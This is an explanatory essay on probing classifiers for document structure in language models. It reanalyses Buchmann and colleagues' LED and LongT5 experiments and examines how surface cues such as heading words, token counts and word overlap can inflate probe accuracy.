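# Surface Cues in Probes for Text Structure: Word Overlap, Token Counts and Heading Words

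## What a probe for text structure measures

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors, without changing the model, to find out what information those vectors hold. Many probes predict properties of a single word or sentence, such as part of speech or sentence length. A probe for structure predicts a relation or a position, such as whether a paragraph is under a certain heading or how many levels below the title it sits.

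Buchmann, Eichler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Document Structure in Long-Document Transformers* that language models receive a document as one flat string, without its outline. If a probe can recover the outline from the vectors, the model's layers may have computed it. The probe may also have reached the right label from simpler features that anyone could count in the raw text, such as a familiar heading word, the length of a passage, or a word that two passages share.

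### From text to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table gives each token one vector, so at this stage "data" has the same vector wherever it occurs. In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt writes such a table as a function from one word to one vector, v → h. A contextual representation is a function of the whole text, (w₁, …, wₙ) → (h₁, …, hₙ), so "data" gets a different vector in each context.

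The model's layers turn the first kind of vector into the second. In a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which adds a weighted mixture of information from other tokens to each token's vector, and a small network, which then processes each vector separately. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a running vector for each token that every attention step and network reads and adds to. BERT-base, a much-studied older model, has twelve such layers. Contextualisation is the change the layers make to a token's vector based on the surrounding text.

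Attention alone takes no account of word order, so designers have to add position information. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, describe the two main ways to do this. An absolute position embedding is a vector for a given position, which the model adds to the token's vector before the first layer. A relative scheme adjusts only the attention step, based on the distance between two tokens, and adds nothing to the token vectors.

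The input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, hold a token's identity and its place in the document under the absolute position scheme, but only its identity under the relative one. Of the two long-document models that Buchmann and colleagues probed, LED uses absolute positions and LongT5 uses relative ones. The scheme may also affect what information remains in higher layers. Lequeu and colleagues trained small encoders with different position schemes and found that the relative versions encoded the large-scale structure of a text only weakly, while the absolute version encoded it and then lost most of it in the last layer. Those encoders had six layers and took at most 512 tokens, so the result may not hold for larger models.

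Pre-training sets the numbers in the lookup table and the layers. The model receives large amounts of text with some words hidden, or with the next word missing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Nobody supplies trees or outlines, but Hewitt's post gives a reason to expect some structure to emerge anyway. Its example is the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". This contains the words "the store was out of food", but predicting the next sentence well depends on linking "was" to "chef". Similarly, a paragraph under "Data" is more likely to mention a sample size than one under "Introduction", so information about a paragraph's heading should help prediction.

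### Training and scoring a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes probing with two functions. The model f produces vectors f_l(x) for an input x at layer l, and the probe g maps those vectors to a property z. The researcher collects texts with known labels, runs them through f with its weights frozen, and stores the vectors. The researcher then fits g on part of this labelled data and uses the rest to measure how often g predicts the right label.

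A text unit, such as a heading, a paragraph or a step in an argument, usually spans many tokens, but a probe needs one vector per unit. Buchmann and colleagues concatenate the vectors of the unit's first and last tokens. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026), which probes for the graph of dependencies between reasoning steps, averages the vectors of all the tokens in a step. An average includes information from every word in the unit, while the first and last tokens carry information about the words in between only to the extent that attention has moved it there.

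Researchers have interpreted high probe accuracy in several ways. Belinkov lists the "quality" of the representation, the "readability" of the information and its "extractability", terms that researchers often use without defining them exactly. Belinkov also asks whether an imaginary score of 87.8 is high or low, and compared with what. Hewitt's post makes the more modest claim that a probe tests a proxy question: whether the model encodes a property in a form that this particular probe can extract.

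Scores for different properties do not share a scale. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) decoded speakers' identities from a speech model with 94.5% balanced accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but did not infer from this which of the two contributes more to the model's vectors. The same caution applies when comparing a probe for depth with a probe for siblings.

### A small document as a tree

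Buchmann and colleagues represent a document as a graph whose nodes are text units. Parent edges record the hierarchy, and "next" edges record the reading order. Take an invented paper with a title and ten further units:

| Unit | Text | Parent | Depth | Tokens | Content words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | Title: "Sleep Loss in Night-Shift Nurses" | none | 0 | 7 | sleep, loss, night, shift, nurses |
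| U1 | Heading: "Introduction" | U0 | 1 | 1 | introduction |
| U2 | Paragraph | U1 | 2 | 95 | nurses, fatigue, errors |
| U3 | Heading: "Methods" | U0 | 1 | 1 | methods |
| U4 | Paragraph | U3 | 2 | 14 | ward, ethics, approval |
| U5 | Heading: "Data" | U3 | 2 | 1 | data |
| U6 | Paragraph | U5 | 3 | 120 | data, wristbands, sleep |
| U7 | Paragraph | U5 | 3 | 80 | data, gaps, wristbands |
| U8 | Heading: "Results" | U0 | 1 | 1 | results |
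| U9 | Heading: "Errors After Short Sleep" | U8 | 2 | 4 | errors, short, sleep |
| U10 | Paragraph | U9 | 3 | 110 | errors, sleep, data |

The parent of a unit is the unit directly above it in the outline, so U5 is the parent of U6. Siblings are units that share a parent, such as U6 and U7. U4 and U5 are also siblings, although U4 is a paragraph and U5 is a heading. The ancestors of a unit are all the units on the path up to and including the title, so the ancestors of U6 are U5, U3 and U0. The depth of a unit is the number of edges between it and the title.

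Path length is the number of edges on the shortest route through the tree between two units. It is 2 between U6 and U7, which meet at "Data", and 5 between U2 and U6, which are connected through the title. Reading order predicts path length poorly. For example, U7 and U8 are adjacent on the page but 4 edges apart in the tree.

### Three forms of probe

The simplest probe is a linear layer on one vector. For a unit with vector h it computes

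scores = W h + b

where W has one row of weights for each possible label and b holds one constant per label. The highest score decides. This form suits properties of a single unit, such as its type (heading or paragraph) or its depth.

Relations involve two units. Buchmann and colleagues place the two vectors end to end and apply a linear layer to the result. For a yes-or-no question this comes down to a single score,

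s = a·h₁ + b·h₂ + c

where a and b are the two halves of one long weight vector, c is a constant, and the probe predicts "yes" when s exceeds zero. Each unit makes its own contribution to the sum. No term multiplies h₁ by h₂, which restricts what this form can do with a word that both units contain.

The third form works on the difference between two vectors. It comes from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, who coined the term "structural probe" for it. Their trees are grammatical: the nodes are the words of a sentence, and an edge links each word to the word it depends on. In the sentence about the chef, "chef" stands one edge from "was" and "store" stands four edges away. The probe consists of a matrix B, and its predicted distance between words i and j is

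d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training looks for the B that brings these squared distances as close as possible to the true numbers of edges, T(i, j). For a sentence of n words the error is

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | T(i, j) − d(i, j)² |

and the division by n² keeps long sentences, which have far more pairs, from dominating. A companion probe fits the squared length ‖Bh‖² to a word's depth, and so indicates which end of an edge is the upper one. To turn distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words at the lowest total distance, and count the correct edges.

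The best layer of BERT-large recovered 82.5% of the edges. Word vectors without context recovered 26.8%, and the same vectors passed through a random, untrained network recovered 59.8%. Linking every word to its neighbour, which uses no information about grammar, recovered 48.9%. The evidence for syntax is therefore the gap between 82.5% and the better baselines.

Later work confirms that probes link two words more readily when they are closer together in the sentence. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, which tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2 and BERT-large. When adverbs put the subject and verb three words apart, accuracy on that link fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training sentences, where most links are between neighbouring words. The probes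 still performed far better than a baseline that used only the distance between words. Vigneaux and colleagues also found that accuracy declined with distance in five models. Distance and the variety of the governing words together predicted most of the difference in accuracy between grammatical relations.

Others have since applied the idea beyond sentences. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fit distance and depth probes to a model as it navigates small binary trees, and Zhong and colleagues apply a linear map to the absolute difference of two vectors. "Probe for structure" covers all of these forms, though "structural probe" is best kept for Hewitt and Manning's kind.

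### Surface cues and shortcuts

A surface cue is a feature that can be counted in the raw text and correlates with a structural label. Within a sentence, one example is how close two words are. For documents, Buchmann and colleagues name words such as "Introduction" and the number of tokens as clues to a unit's type, and shared words as a hint at the relation between two units. A cue becomes a shortcut when it lets a probe succeed without the representation that researchers infer from that success.

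In the invented paper, a rule based only on token counts correctly labels all ten units below the title. The rule labels a unit a heading if it has fewer than ten tokens and a paragraph otherwise.

Parenthood is harder to predict by counting words, but counting still helps. The paper has five headings and five paragraphs, which make 25 possible pairs, five of them true parent and child. Suppose a rule calls a heading the parent of a paragraph whenever the two share one of the listed content words. The rule doesn't represent a tree, yet it finds three of the five true pairs: "Data" with U6, "Data" with U7, and "Errors After Short Sleep" with U10. It misses the pairs for "Introduction" and "Methods", whose paragraphs do not repeat the heading. It also wrongly accepts three of the 20 false pairs, including "Data" with U10, a results paragraph that mentions data. On a test with equal numbers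 of true and false pairs, the rule would average 72.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

A probe's success does not by itself show that the model built a representation of structure. Zhong and colleagues make the more careful claim that if a simple probe recovers depth, distance and adjacency at some layer, that layer contains a linearly accessible encoding of the graph. This is hard to dispute as a claim about information, since vectors that yield the right labels on new examples must hold something that correlates with those labels. To conclude that the model built the representation, we must also show that the layers produced the information rather than passing it along from the input embeddings, and that the information concerns the relation itself rather than a word or length that tends to accompany it.

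Accuracy alone supports neither premise. Shen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the second using a hypothetical probe that predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words almost always occur in one category, so the probe may identify the word and infer the category from it. Belinkov raises a separate question, whether the model uses the information for its own predictions, which no score on stored vectors can settle.

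The effect of surface cues varies in practice. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares probe accuracies across 40 sets of sentences, each built around one grammatical phenomenon. Accuracy increased with the sets' similarity in sentence length and vocabulary, but not by enough to explain the probes' success.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) gives a starker case. It uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's query calls for. On ordinary queries, the probes were right 94.0% of the time, but a classifier using only word counts reached 83.3%. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell to 60.5% and the word-count classifier's to 38.6%. The probes' drop suggests that they also relied on wording, although the misleading queries may be harder in other ways too. But their lead over the word-count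 classifier doubled from 11 points to 22, so the model's vectors held information that word counts lack, and the test on ordinary queries had understated how much.

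## The document-structure experiment and its two controls

Buchmann and colleagues presented their study in March 2024 at EACL, the European computational linguistics conference. They probed versions of LED and LongT5 with 162 million and 220 million parameters, which are small by current standards. The study is still useful because they applied the same two controls to seven structural properties. They also report the number of test examples per label, so readers can work out how much accuracy remains without context or without trained layers.

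Both models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The probes use only the encoder. To handle long inputs, the encoder limits most tokens to attending to nearby text and adds some attention across the whole document.

### Papers, tasks and labels

The documents come from F1000Research, an open science platform. Buchmann and colleagues took the first version of each paper, removed all non-text content, and dropped papers longer than 16,384 tokens, the most that LED can read. That left 2,499 papers.

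The table lists the seven tasks, with example answers from the invented paper on night-shift nurses. Chance here means the accuracy of always predicting the most common label in the test set.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Labels in the test set | Example | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node type | The kind of unit | section heading, subsection heading, paragraph | U5: subsection heading | 39.96% |
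| Sibling | Whether two units share a parent | yes, no | U6 and U7: yes | 50% |
| Ancestor | Whether one unit is on the other's path up to the title | yes, no | U3 and U6: yes | 50% |
| Position | Where a unit comes among its siblings | begin, inside, end | U3: inside | 33.33% |
| Parent | Whether one unit is the other's parent | yes, no | U3 and U6: no | 50% |
| Tree depth | Edges between a unit and the title | 1 to 4 | U6: 3 | 38.95% |
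| Path length | Edges between two units | 1 to 7 | U7 and U8: 4 | 20.01% |

Buchmann and colleagues call the parent task "parent predecessor" and the path-length task "structural". In their definition of the position task, the third label is "outside", but their label counts list it as "end", which fits the task better.

The node-type task is partly a depth task, because a subsection heading is a section heading at depth 2 or more. Buchmann and colleagues split the two to make the task harder. They also left titles and abstracts out of this task, since each occurs only once per paper.

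They balanced the labels within each paper by discarding surplus examples. This stops a probe from gaining accuracy through features of a whole paper, such as its topic, that correlate with one label. The yes-or-no tasks are exactly balanced, with 7,999 true and 7,999 false pairs in the test set. The balance is looser where some papers lack a label. The node-type test set has 2,369 paragraphs but only 1,262 subsection headings, and three test units are at depth 4.

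### From a paper to a prediction

In the main condition, which Buchmann and colleagues call "vanilla", the trained encoder reads the whole paper. Every layer produces a vector for every token, and the probe combines the layers into a weighted sum:

h = Σₗ sₗ h⁽ˡ⁾

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the token's vector at layer l, and sₗ is that layer's weight. The probe learns these weights and its linear layer separately for each task, while the encoder stays frozen. Each token vector has 768 numbers, so joining the vectors of a unit's first and last tokens gives 1,536, and a pair of units gives 3,072.

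This choice of tokens treats headings and paragraphs very differently. The unit vector for the one-token heading "Data" covers the whole heading, while the vector for the 120-token paragraph U6 uses only the first and last tokens, which contain information from the other 118 only where attention has carried it there.

In the isolated-unit control, which the study calls "atomic", the trained encoder reads each unit by itself. In the untrained-model control, called "random", the encoder reads the whole paper, but every layer has random weights except the embedding layer, which keeps its trained values. Buchmann and colleagues use the first control to measure the effect of context and the second to measure the effect of pre-training. Since the embeddings also come from pre-training, the second comparison measures only what the other trained layers add.

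### The scores

All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task | LED | LED, isolated units | LED, untrained | LongT5 | LongT5, isolated units | LongT5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node type | 93.98 | 92.75 | 88.21 | 95.28 | 91.84 | 88.21 |
| Sibling | 64.93 | 60.26 | 58.36 | 65.85 | 50.79 | 57.41 |
| Ancestor | 89.53 | 87.30 | 86.73 | 89.38 | 86.60 | 84.81 |
| Position | 86.05 | 65.53 | 56.44 | 91.95 | 61.05 | 57.97 |
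| Parent | 85.68 | 84.82 | 82.90 | 86.13 | 83.77 | 81.54 |
| Tree depth | 84.12 | 82.41 | 73.76 | 87.88 | 78.90 | 73.40 |
| Path length | 41.49 | 40.64 | 35.33 | 42.97 | 34.68 | 33.49 |

The trained encoder given the full paper scores highest on every task, but its lead varies widely. On the position task, it beats the untrained control by 30 points in LED and 34 in LongT5. Context matters a great deal for this task because a paragraph's own text seldom shows whether another paragraph follows it under the same heading.

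On the parent and ancestor tasks, LED's lead over its untrained control is only 2.8 points. (Buchmann and colleagues report a gap of 2.7 points for LED's node-type probe in their text, but their results table shows 5.8.) With about 16,000 test pairs, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 0.4 points, so 2.8 points is unlikely to be noise. LED's 0.9-point lead over isolated units on the parent task is less certain, especially since pairs from the same paper are not independent.

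That last comparison makes it harder to treat the parent score as evidence of a document tree. The encoder processed the two units separately, without the rest of the paper, and the probe still predicted parenthood almost as well as with the full document.

Buchmann and colleagues were surprised that sibling scores were so far below parent scores, because knowing the parents of two units is enough to tell whether they are siblings. They suggest that combining the parent information from two units is difficult. For their probe, it is in fact impossible in general. Suppose that each unit's vector identifies its parent perfectly, and that there are two possible parents, P and Q. The probe adds a contribution f from the first unit, a contribution g from the second, and a constant c. To recognise siblings it would need

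f(P) + g(P) + c > 0 and f(Q) + g(Q) + c > 0

for the pairs that share a parent, and

f(P) + g(Q) + c < 0 and f(Q) + g(P) + c < 0

for those that do not. Adding the first two inequalities makes f(P) + f(Q) + g(P) + g(Q) + 2c positive, and adding the last two makes the same sum negative. No choice of weights satisfies all four. The probe can succeed only if the encoder's layers have already done some of the comparing, or if other clues help.

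The parent task also requires a match between two units, and the same kind of probe gets about 86% on it. Adding up separate clues about each unit is probably more useful in this task than in the other. For example, the first unit is more likely to be the parent if it is a heading, and the second is more likely to be its child if it is a paragraph. A high parent score therefore doesn't show that the vectors identify each unit's parent, and the gap between the two tasks is less puzzling if we don't assume that they do.

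### How much of the accuracy the controls recover

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across tasks with different chance levels. The above-chance share corrects for this:

share = (control accuracy − chance) / (vanilla accuracy − chance)

In LED's node-type task, for example, 2,369 of the 5,929 test units are paragraphs, the most common label, so chance is 2,369 / 5,929 = 39.96%. The untrained control scores 88.21%, which is 48.25 points above chance, and the vanilla model scores 93.98%, which is 54.02 points above. The control's share of the vanilla model's gain over chance is therefore 48.25 / 54.02, or 89%.

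The same calculation gives these shares for the other tasks:

| Task | LED, untrained | LED, isolated units | LongT5, untrained | LongT5, isolated units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 93% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| Parent | 92% | 98% | 87% | 93% |
| Node type | 89% | 98% | 87% | 94% |
| Tree depth | 77% | 96% | 70% | 82% |
| Path length | 71% | 96% | 59% | 64% |
| Sibling | 56% | 69% | 47% | 5% |
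| Position | 44% | 61% | 42% | 47% |

For three of the seven tasks, a probe on an encoder with random layers achieves about nine-tenths of the LED probe's gain over chance. Most of the score on these tasks is therefore available without trained layers, so the score alone is weak evidence for what those layers compute. The vanilla probe may still rely on different clues from the control.

The trained layers look somewhat more useful when measured by errors. In LED they cut node-type errors by about half, from 11.79% to 6.02%, even though the untrained control already reaches 89% of the trained model's above-chance accuracy. On the parent task they cut errors by only about a sixth, from 17.10% to 14.32%.

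Buchmann and colleagues conclude that both models learn to represent document structure during pre-training, with room for improvement. They also acknowledge that where the gap to the untrained control is small, the input embeddings must contain much of the information needed. The position scores support their conclusion well, and the tree-depth scores support it moderately. The parent and ancestor tasks test hierarchy most directly, but their scores add little support. Pre-training has a real but small effect on these two tasks, and "pre-training teaches document structure" is too broad a summary of that effect.

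### Layer weights and the named cues

The learned weights sₗ give some indication of which layers each probe drew its information from. In the untrained controls, the probes put most of their weight on the first layer. LED's probes spread their weight fairly evenly across layers when given the full document, but shifted it towards the last layer when given isolated units, on every task except node type and tree depth. LongT5's probes put all their weight on the last layer with either input.

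In an appendix, Buchmann and colleagues interpret this pattern. They reason that random layers add no useful information, so the probe in the untrained control has to rely on the input embeddings. They name heading words, token counts and shared words as cues, and add that the types of two units can also hint at the relation between them. For LED's isolated units, they argue that the position embeddings still reflect a unit's length, which would explain why the node-type probe needed the later layers less.

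This passage explains the scores after the fact. Buchmann and colleagues did not run an experiment that removed one cue at a time, for instance by replacing "Introduction" with a neutral word or by matching headings and paragraphs for length, so the study doesn't measure how much each cue contributes.

Some of its results fit the explanation poorly. The untrained versions of LED and LongT5 both score 88.21% on node type. In LED, the position vectors of the first and last tokens reveal a unit's length, but LongT5 has no such vectors in its input embeddings, so length may matter less than the passage suggests. In both models, a probe could use the final full stop, which most paragraphs have and most headings lack. Word overlap is also a doubtful explanation for the untrained control, because the input embeddings of a long paragraph's first and last tokens contain none of the words in between.

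The weights also need to be interpreted with caution. A layer with larger vectors contributes more to the sum at the same weight, and when several layers hold the same information, the probe can use any of them. LongT5's sibling score on isolated units, 50.79%, also suggests that the probe did not always find the best weights. The input embeddings of a unit's first and last tokens are the same in both LongT5 controls, and the untrained control reached 57.41% while relying mainly on them. The probe on isolated units could probably have come close to that score by using the first layer. Instead, it put all its weight on the last layer and scored near chance, so I would not treat the 5% share in the table as a measure of what isolated text contains.

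### How the false pairs were chosen

For pair tasks, the score also depends on which false pairs the probe must reject. Buchmann and colleagues specify only that they downsampled within each document.

In the invented paper, the choice of false pairs changes how well a simple rule scores. The paper's 11 units form 110 ordered pairs, ten of which are true parent and child. Half of the 100 false pairs have a paragraph in the parent's place, and a paragraph is never a parent in these trees. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the first unit is not a paragraph therefore accepts all the true pairs and rejects half of the false ones. If the false pairs are a random sample, the rule scores 75% on a balanced test. If every false pair instead had a heading in the parent's place and a paragraph in the child's, it would score only 50%.

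The untrained controls score 82.90% and 81.54% on the parent task. Recognising paragraphs could account for most of their lead over chance under random sampling, but none of it under stricter sampling, which would make the scores much more impressive. Buchmann and colleagues released their code and probing data, so other researchers can check the sampling rule or rerun the probes on harder pairs.

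### Adding structure to the input

In the second half of the study, Buchmann and colleagues gave the models the missing structure directly. They put special tokens before each unit, or added extra vectors to its token embeddings, to mark its type or depth. In a simpler version, they put the same separator token before every unit to mark only the boundaries. They then trained each model for another 15,000 steps on the relevant papers.

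The separator version is a good baseline for the other versions because it had the same extra training. Compared with this baseline, marking depth through both tokens and vectors raised LED's accuracy on tree depth from 85.64% to 99.96%, as expected. Position rose from 87.13% to 96.30% and path length from 40.68% to 55.94%. The parent score rose only from 86.30% to 88.68%, and the sibling score from 65.87% to 69.43%. Even with every unit's depth in the input, the probe gained little on these two tasks, which again suggests that it has difficulty comparing two units.

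Node-type accuracy also rose to nearly 100%. Depth isn't quite enough to solve this task, although Buchmann and colleagues say it is, because U4 and U5 are both at depth 2 but one is a paragraph and the other is a subsection heading. The probe must still have used something else to separate headings from paragraphs, and it did so almost without error, so the original node-type probe's mistakes were probably mostly confusions between section and subsection headings.

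Buchmann and colleagues also tested whether the added structure helped with practical tasks, using two datasets. QASPER contains questions about language-technology papers, and Evidence Inference contains questions about whether a clinical study found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. For both, the model must also select the paragraphs that contain the evidence. The largest gain was in LongT5's selection of evidence from the clinical studies, where F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose by 6.84 points. Separators alone raised it by 5.53 points. For LED, the corresponding gains were 5.52 and 5.26 points, so most of the benefit on this task came from marking where units begin.

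Xiang (2026), in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, reports a similar pattern in small language models that receive each token's paragraph number as part of its position. Xiang replaced the true numbers in the trained models and measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the loss was 5.411 with the true numbers, 5.758 with the same number for every token, and 5.479 with a regular grid that started a new paragraph number every 132 tokens. The grid kept about 80% of the benefit of the true numbers.

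### Probe scores and practical tasks

Buchmann and colleagues also correlated probe accuracy with performance on the practical tasks, across the original model and its nine modified versions. For LED, the ancestor probe correlated with evidence selection on QASPER at 0.61 and with answer quality at 0.48. For LongT5, the parent probe correlated with evidence selection at 0.61 on QASPER and 0.65 on Evidence Inference. LongT5's correlations with answer generation and classification were mostly negative. The node-type probe had no significant correlation with any task.

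They take the significant correlations as a sign that a better representation of structure led to the better performance. This is plausible, particularly since the ancestor and parent probes stand out rather than the easier node-type probe. But the data are limited. Each version of a model had three training runs but only one probe score, so each correlation involves just ten distinct probe scores. The ancestor scores of the LED versions all lie between 89.5% and 91.8%. Markers that make boundaries clearer might also improve the probes and the practical tasks independently of each other.

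### Later work on other models

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning each token can attend only to earlier ones. Buchmann and colleagues noted that their method would work on such models but would need a lot of computing power. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the seven tasks on a decoder-only model.

A replication with a decoder-only model would have to reconsider which vector represents each unit of text. In such a model, the vector of a paragraph's first token cannot carry information about the rest of the paragraph, and a heading's vectors cannot carry information about the text below it. Any trace of the parent relation therefore has to be in the child's vectors.

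Lequeu and colleagues did the closest work on document structure, though with small encoders. They trained linear probes to predict how many segments, such as sentences or paragraphs, precede a token. The best R² scores, where 1 is perfect prediction, were 0.95 for the model with absolute positions, 0.47 for the one with a learned relative scheme, and 0.30 for the one with rotary positions, the relative scheme common in current models. In each model, scores for predicting the token's position in the text were close to these. A token further into a text nearly always has more segments before it, so the probe may have relied on position rather than structure. Both relative models did much better at predicting how far a token was through its own segment, reaching 0.68 with the learned scheme and 0.73 with rotary positions. This may help explain why LongT5, with only relative positions, did so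 well on the position task, which also concerns a unit's immediate surroundings.

Dawes and colleagues extended their depth and distance probes from synthetic trees to mathematical reasoning, where they found similar but weaker structure.

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) best fills the gap in the 2024 design, though it concerns a different kind of graph. Sun and Kazakov probed Qwen3-32B, a decoder-only model, as it handled customer-service requests by calling outside functions. An edge links two calls when the later one uses output from the earlier one, such as a customer's ID. They joined two vectors and applied a linear probe, as Buchmann and colleagues did, but unlike them specified the false pairs exactly: every pair of calls in the same session, in order, without an edge. There were 286 true pairs and 843 false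 ones.

Sun and Kazakov also trained classifiers that had no access to the model's vectors. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random true pair above a random false one, so chance is 0.5. The probe scored 0.869. A classifier using only the order and number of the calls scored 0.792, and a text-only baseline that also used the functions' names and overlapping text scored 0.830. This baseline recovered 89% of the probe's above-chance performance, and the remaining difference of 0.039 was statistically reliable (95% interval 0.012 to 0.063). The baseline is strong partly because of how the task was built, since Sun and Kazakov defined an edge by finding at least four characters of one call's output in the arguments of the other.

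## Heading words and the type of a text unit

The heading word itself is the most direct of the cues that Buchmann and colleagues name. A unit containing only the word "Introduction" is almost certainly a section heading, and a probe can learn this without any information about the rest of the paper. How well the cue works depends on how often authors reuse the same headings and how much of each heading the probe receives.

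### How often stock headings recur

Thelwall (2019), in *The Rhetorical Structure of Science?*, counted the section titles in 1.1 million research articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of mainly biomedical papers. Before counting, Thelwall removed initial numbers and merged close variants such as "Method" and "Methods". "Results" appeared in 44% of the articles, "Introduction" and "Discussion" in 43% each, and "Conclusions" in 27%. The rates differed greatly by field, with an "Introduction" in 86% of articles in physics and astronomy but only 8% in historical studies.

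Other counts are much higher. *On the Composition of Scientific Abstracts* (2016) reports that 98% of research articles in seven PLOS journals contain an introduction, methods, results and discussion, an order that PLOS encourages in its author guidelines. Thelwall's collection includes PLOS ONE, the largest of these journals, so part of the gap must come from how sections were counted. The 2016 paper treats "Methods and Model" and "Materials and Methods" as one type of section, while Thelwall counted most titles separately. Thelwall also cites older figures by Simone Teufel, who found the four standard names in at least 92% of 103 cardiology papers. Of 80 computational linguistics papers, 79% had an "Introduction" but only 16% had a "Discussion".

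Stock headings are a minority of all headings even where they are common. Summing Thelwall's percentages gives an average article about 2.2 of the nine most common headings, 0.4 administrative headings such as "Author contributions", and 4.4 others, so the nine stock headings make up roughly a third of the total. The rest include headings familiar within one field, such as "Cell culture" and "Western blot analysis", and many that occur only once.

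*Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (Verdi, Dalsgaard and Sinatra, 2026) provides evidence of how much a heading's words reveal about its role. The researchers labelled the sections of 15.7 million papers by matching headings against a word list and a set of patterns. Unmatched headings usually took the label of the heading before. When the researchers compared these labels with human annotations of about 100 papers, the rules had found 97% of the headings that people assigned to the conclusion, 73% for the methods, and only 9% for a literature review. Literature reviews often have descriptive titles that no general word list contains.

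Buchmann and colleagues do not report how often stock headings occur in their F1000Research papers. If the pattern there is similar, a probe that had only memorised complete headings would miss many headings. It could still do well by learning single words, since "Patients and methods" and "Statistical methods" both end in "methods".

### Capitals, numbers and full stops

Headings also differ from paragraphs in form. Budhiraja and Mago (2018), in *A Supervised Learning Approach For Heading Detection*, trained classifiers to find headings in 500 PDF files. The most useful features included the number of words, the use of capitals, and the numbers of verbs, nouns and numerals, because headings tend to be short, capitalised and without verbs. The best classifier was 96.95% accurate, but it also used font size and bold type, which a language model does not receive, so this figure does not show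 how accurately headings can be detected from text alone.

Some of these features reveal a heading's level as well as its type. The software behind *OARelatedWork* (2024), a dataset of related-work sections, rebuilds the hierarchy of a paper's headings from their numbers. Where numbers are missing, it relies on writing habits, such as some papers' use of capitals for all top-level headings.

A final full stop is probably the best single sign that a text unit is a paragraph, and a probe that uses only the unit's first and last tokens can detect it.

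### What the first and last tokens reveal

For LongT5, whose input embeddings contain no positions, the probe in the untrained control amounts roughly to two lookup tables. For each type, it computes

score(type) = u(first token) + v(last token) + b

where u and v each assign a number to every token in the vocabulary, and b is a constant. For the heading "Data", both tables receive the same token. For "Errors After Short Sleep", they receive "Errors" and "Sleep", and the two words in between have no effect. For a paragraph, the last token is usually a full stop, which can add a large number to the paragraph score.

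Numbering may be less useful to this probe than to a person. If the tokeniser splits "3.2 Data" at the dot, the first token is "3", just as in "3 Methods". The ".2" that marks the lower level falls in the middle, so the input embeddings of the first and last tokens do not include it.

The full stop alone cannot explain the control's 88.21% accuracy on node type. The test set has 2,369 paragraphs, 2,298 section headings and 1,262 subsection headings. A probe that recognised every paragraph but called every heading a section heading would get 4,667 of the 5,929 units right, or 78.7%. The untrained control gets about 5,230 right. Even if it gets every paragraph right, it must also label at least 2,861 of the 3,560 headings correctly, or 80%, compared with 65% for always answering "section". The words in the headings must account for much of this difference. "Introduction" and "Results" are usually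 section headings, while "Participants" and "Statistical analysis" are more often subsection headings.

Only LED's input embeddings reveal a unit's length. If length added much to what the tokens already reveal, LED's untrained control should have scored higher than LongT5's. Their equal scores suggest that token identity is the main cue for node type in both models, and the similar tree-depth scores of 73.76% and 73.40% also support this.

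This is an inference from two scores, not an experimental result. The models have different vocabularies and token vectors, and Buchmann and colleagues trained the two sets of probes with different learning rates, so some other advantage of LongT5 may have made up for the missing positions. Length could also be a good cue on its own. A full stop and a high token count usually occur in the same units, so a probe that can use one gains little from the other.

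### How type leaks into relations

On the parent task, the rule "yes if the first unit is a heading", counting the title as a heading, scored 75% on the night-shift paper with randomly chosen false pairs. It works for the ancestor task too. If q is the share of false pairs with a paragraph in first place, then on any balanced test

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5q

To match LED's untrained control, this rule would need a q of about 0.73 on the ancestor task, where the control scores 86.73%, and about 0.66 on the parent task, where the control scores 82.90%.

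If Buchmann and colleagues drew the false pairs at random, q would be close to the share of paragraphs among all units. For example, a larger paper with a title, five sections, three subsections in each section and four paragraphs in each subsection would have 81 units, 60 of them paragraphs. With random false pairs, q is 0.75 for the parent task and 0.77 for the ancestor task, so the rule scores 87.5% and 88.3%.

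The rule would then beat the untrained control and also the trained LED on the parent task, where LED scores 85.68% with the full document. Real papers are less regular, and the sampling may have been stricter. But the published scores don't rule out that type accounts for most of the success on these two tasks.

Type does not fully explain why the control scores nearly four points higher on ancestor than on parent, since random sampling would give almost the same q for both tasks. This may be because some headings are easier to recognise than others. In the imagined paper, 72% of the true ancestor pairs start with the title or a main section heading, which is often a stock word, while 75% of the true parent pairs start with a subsection heading.

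The same rule is almost useless for siblings, because two paragraphs can be siblings and so can two headings. In the imagined paper, "yes if the first unit is a heading" scores 48%, and the opposite rule scores 52%.

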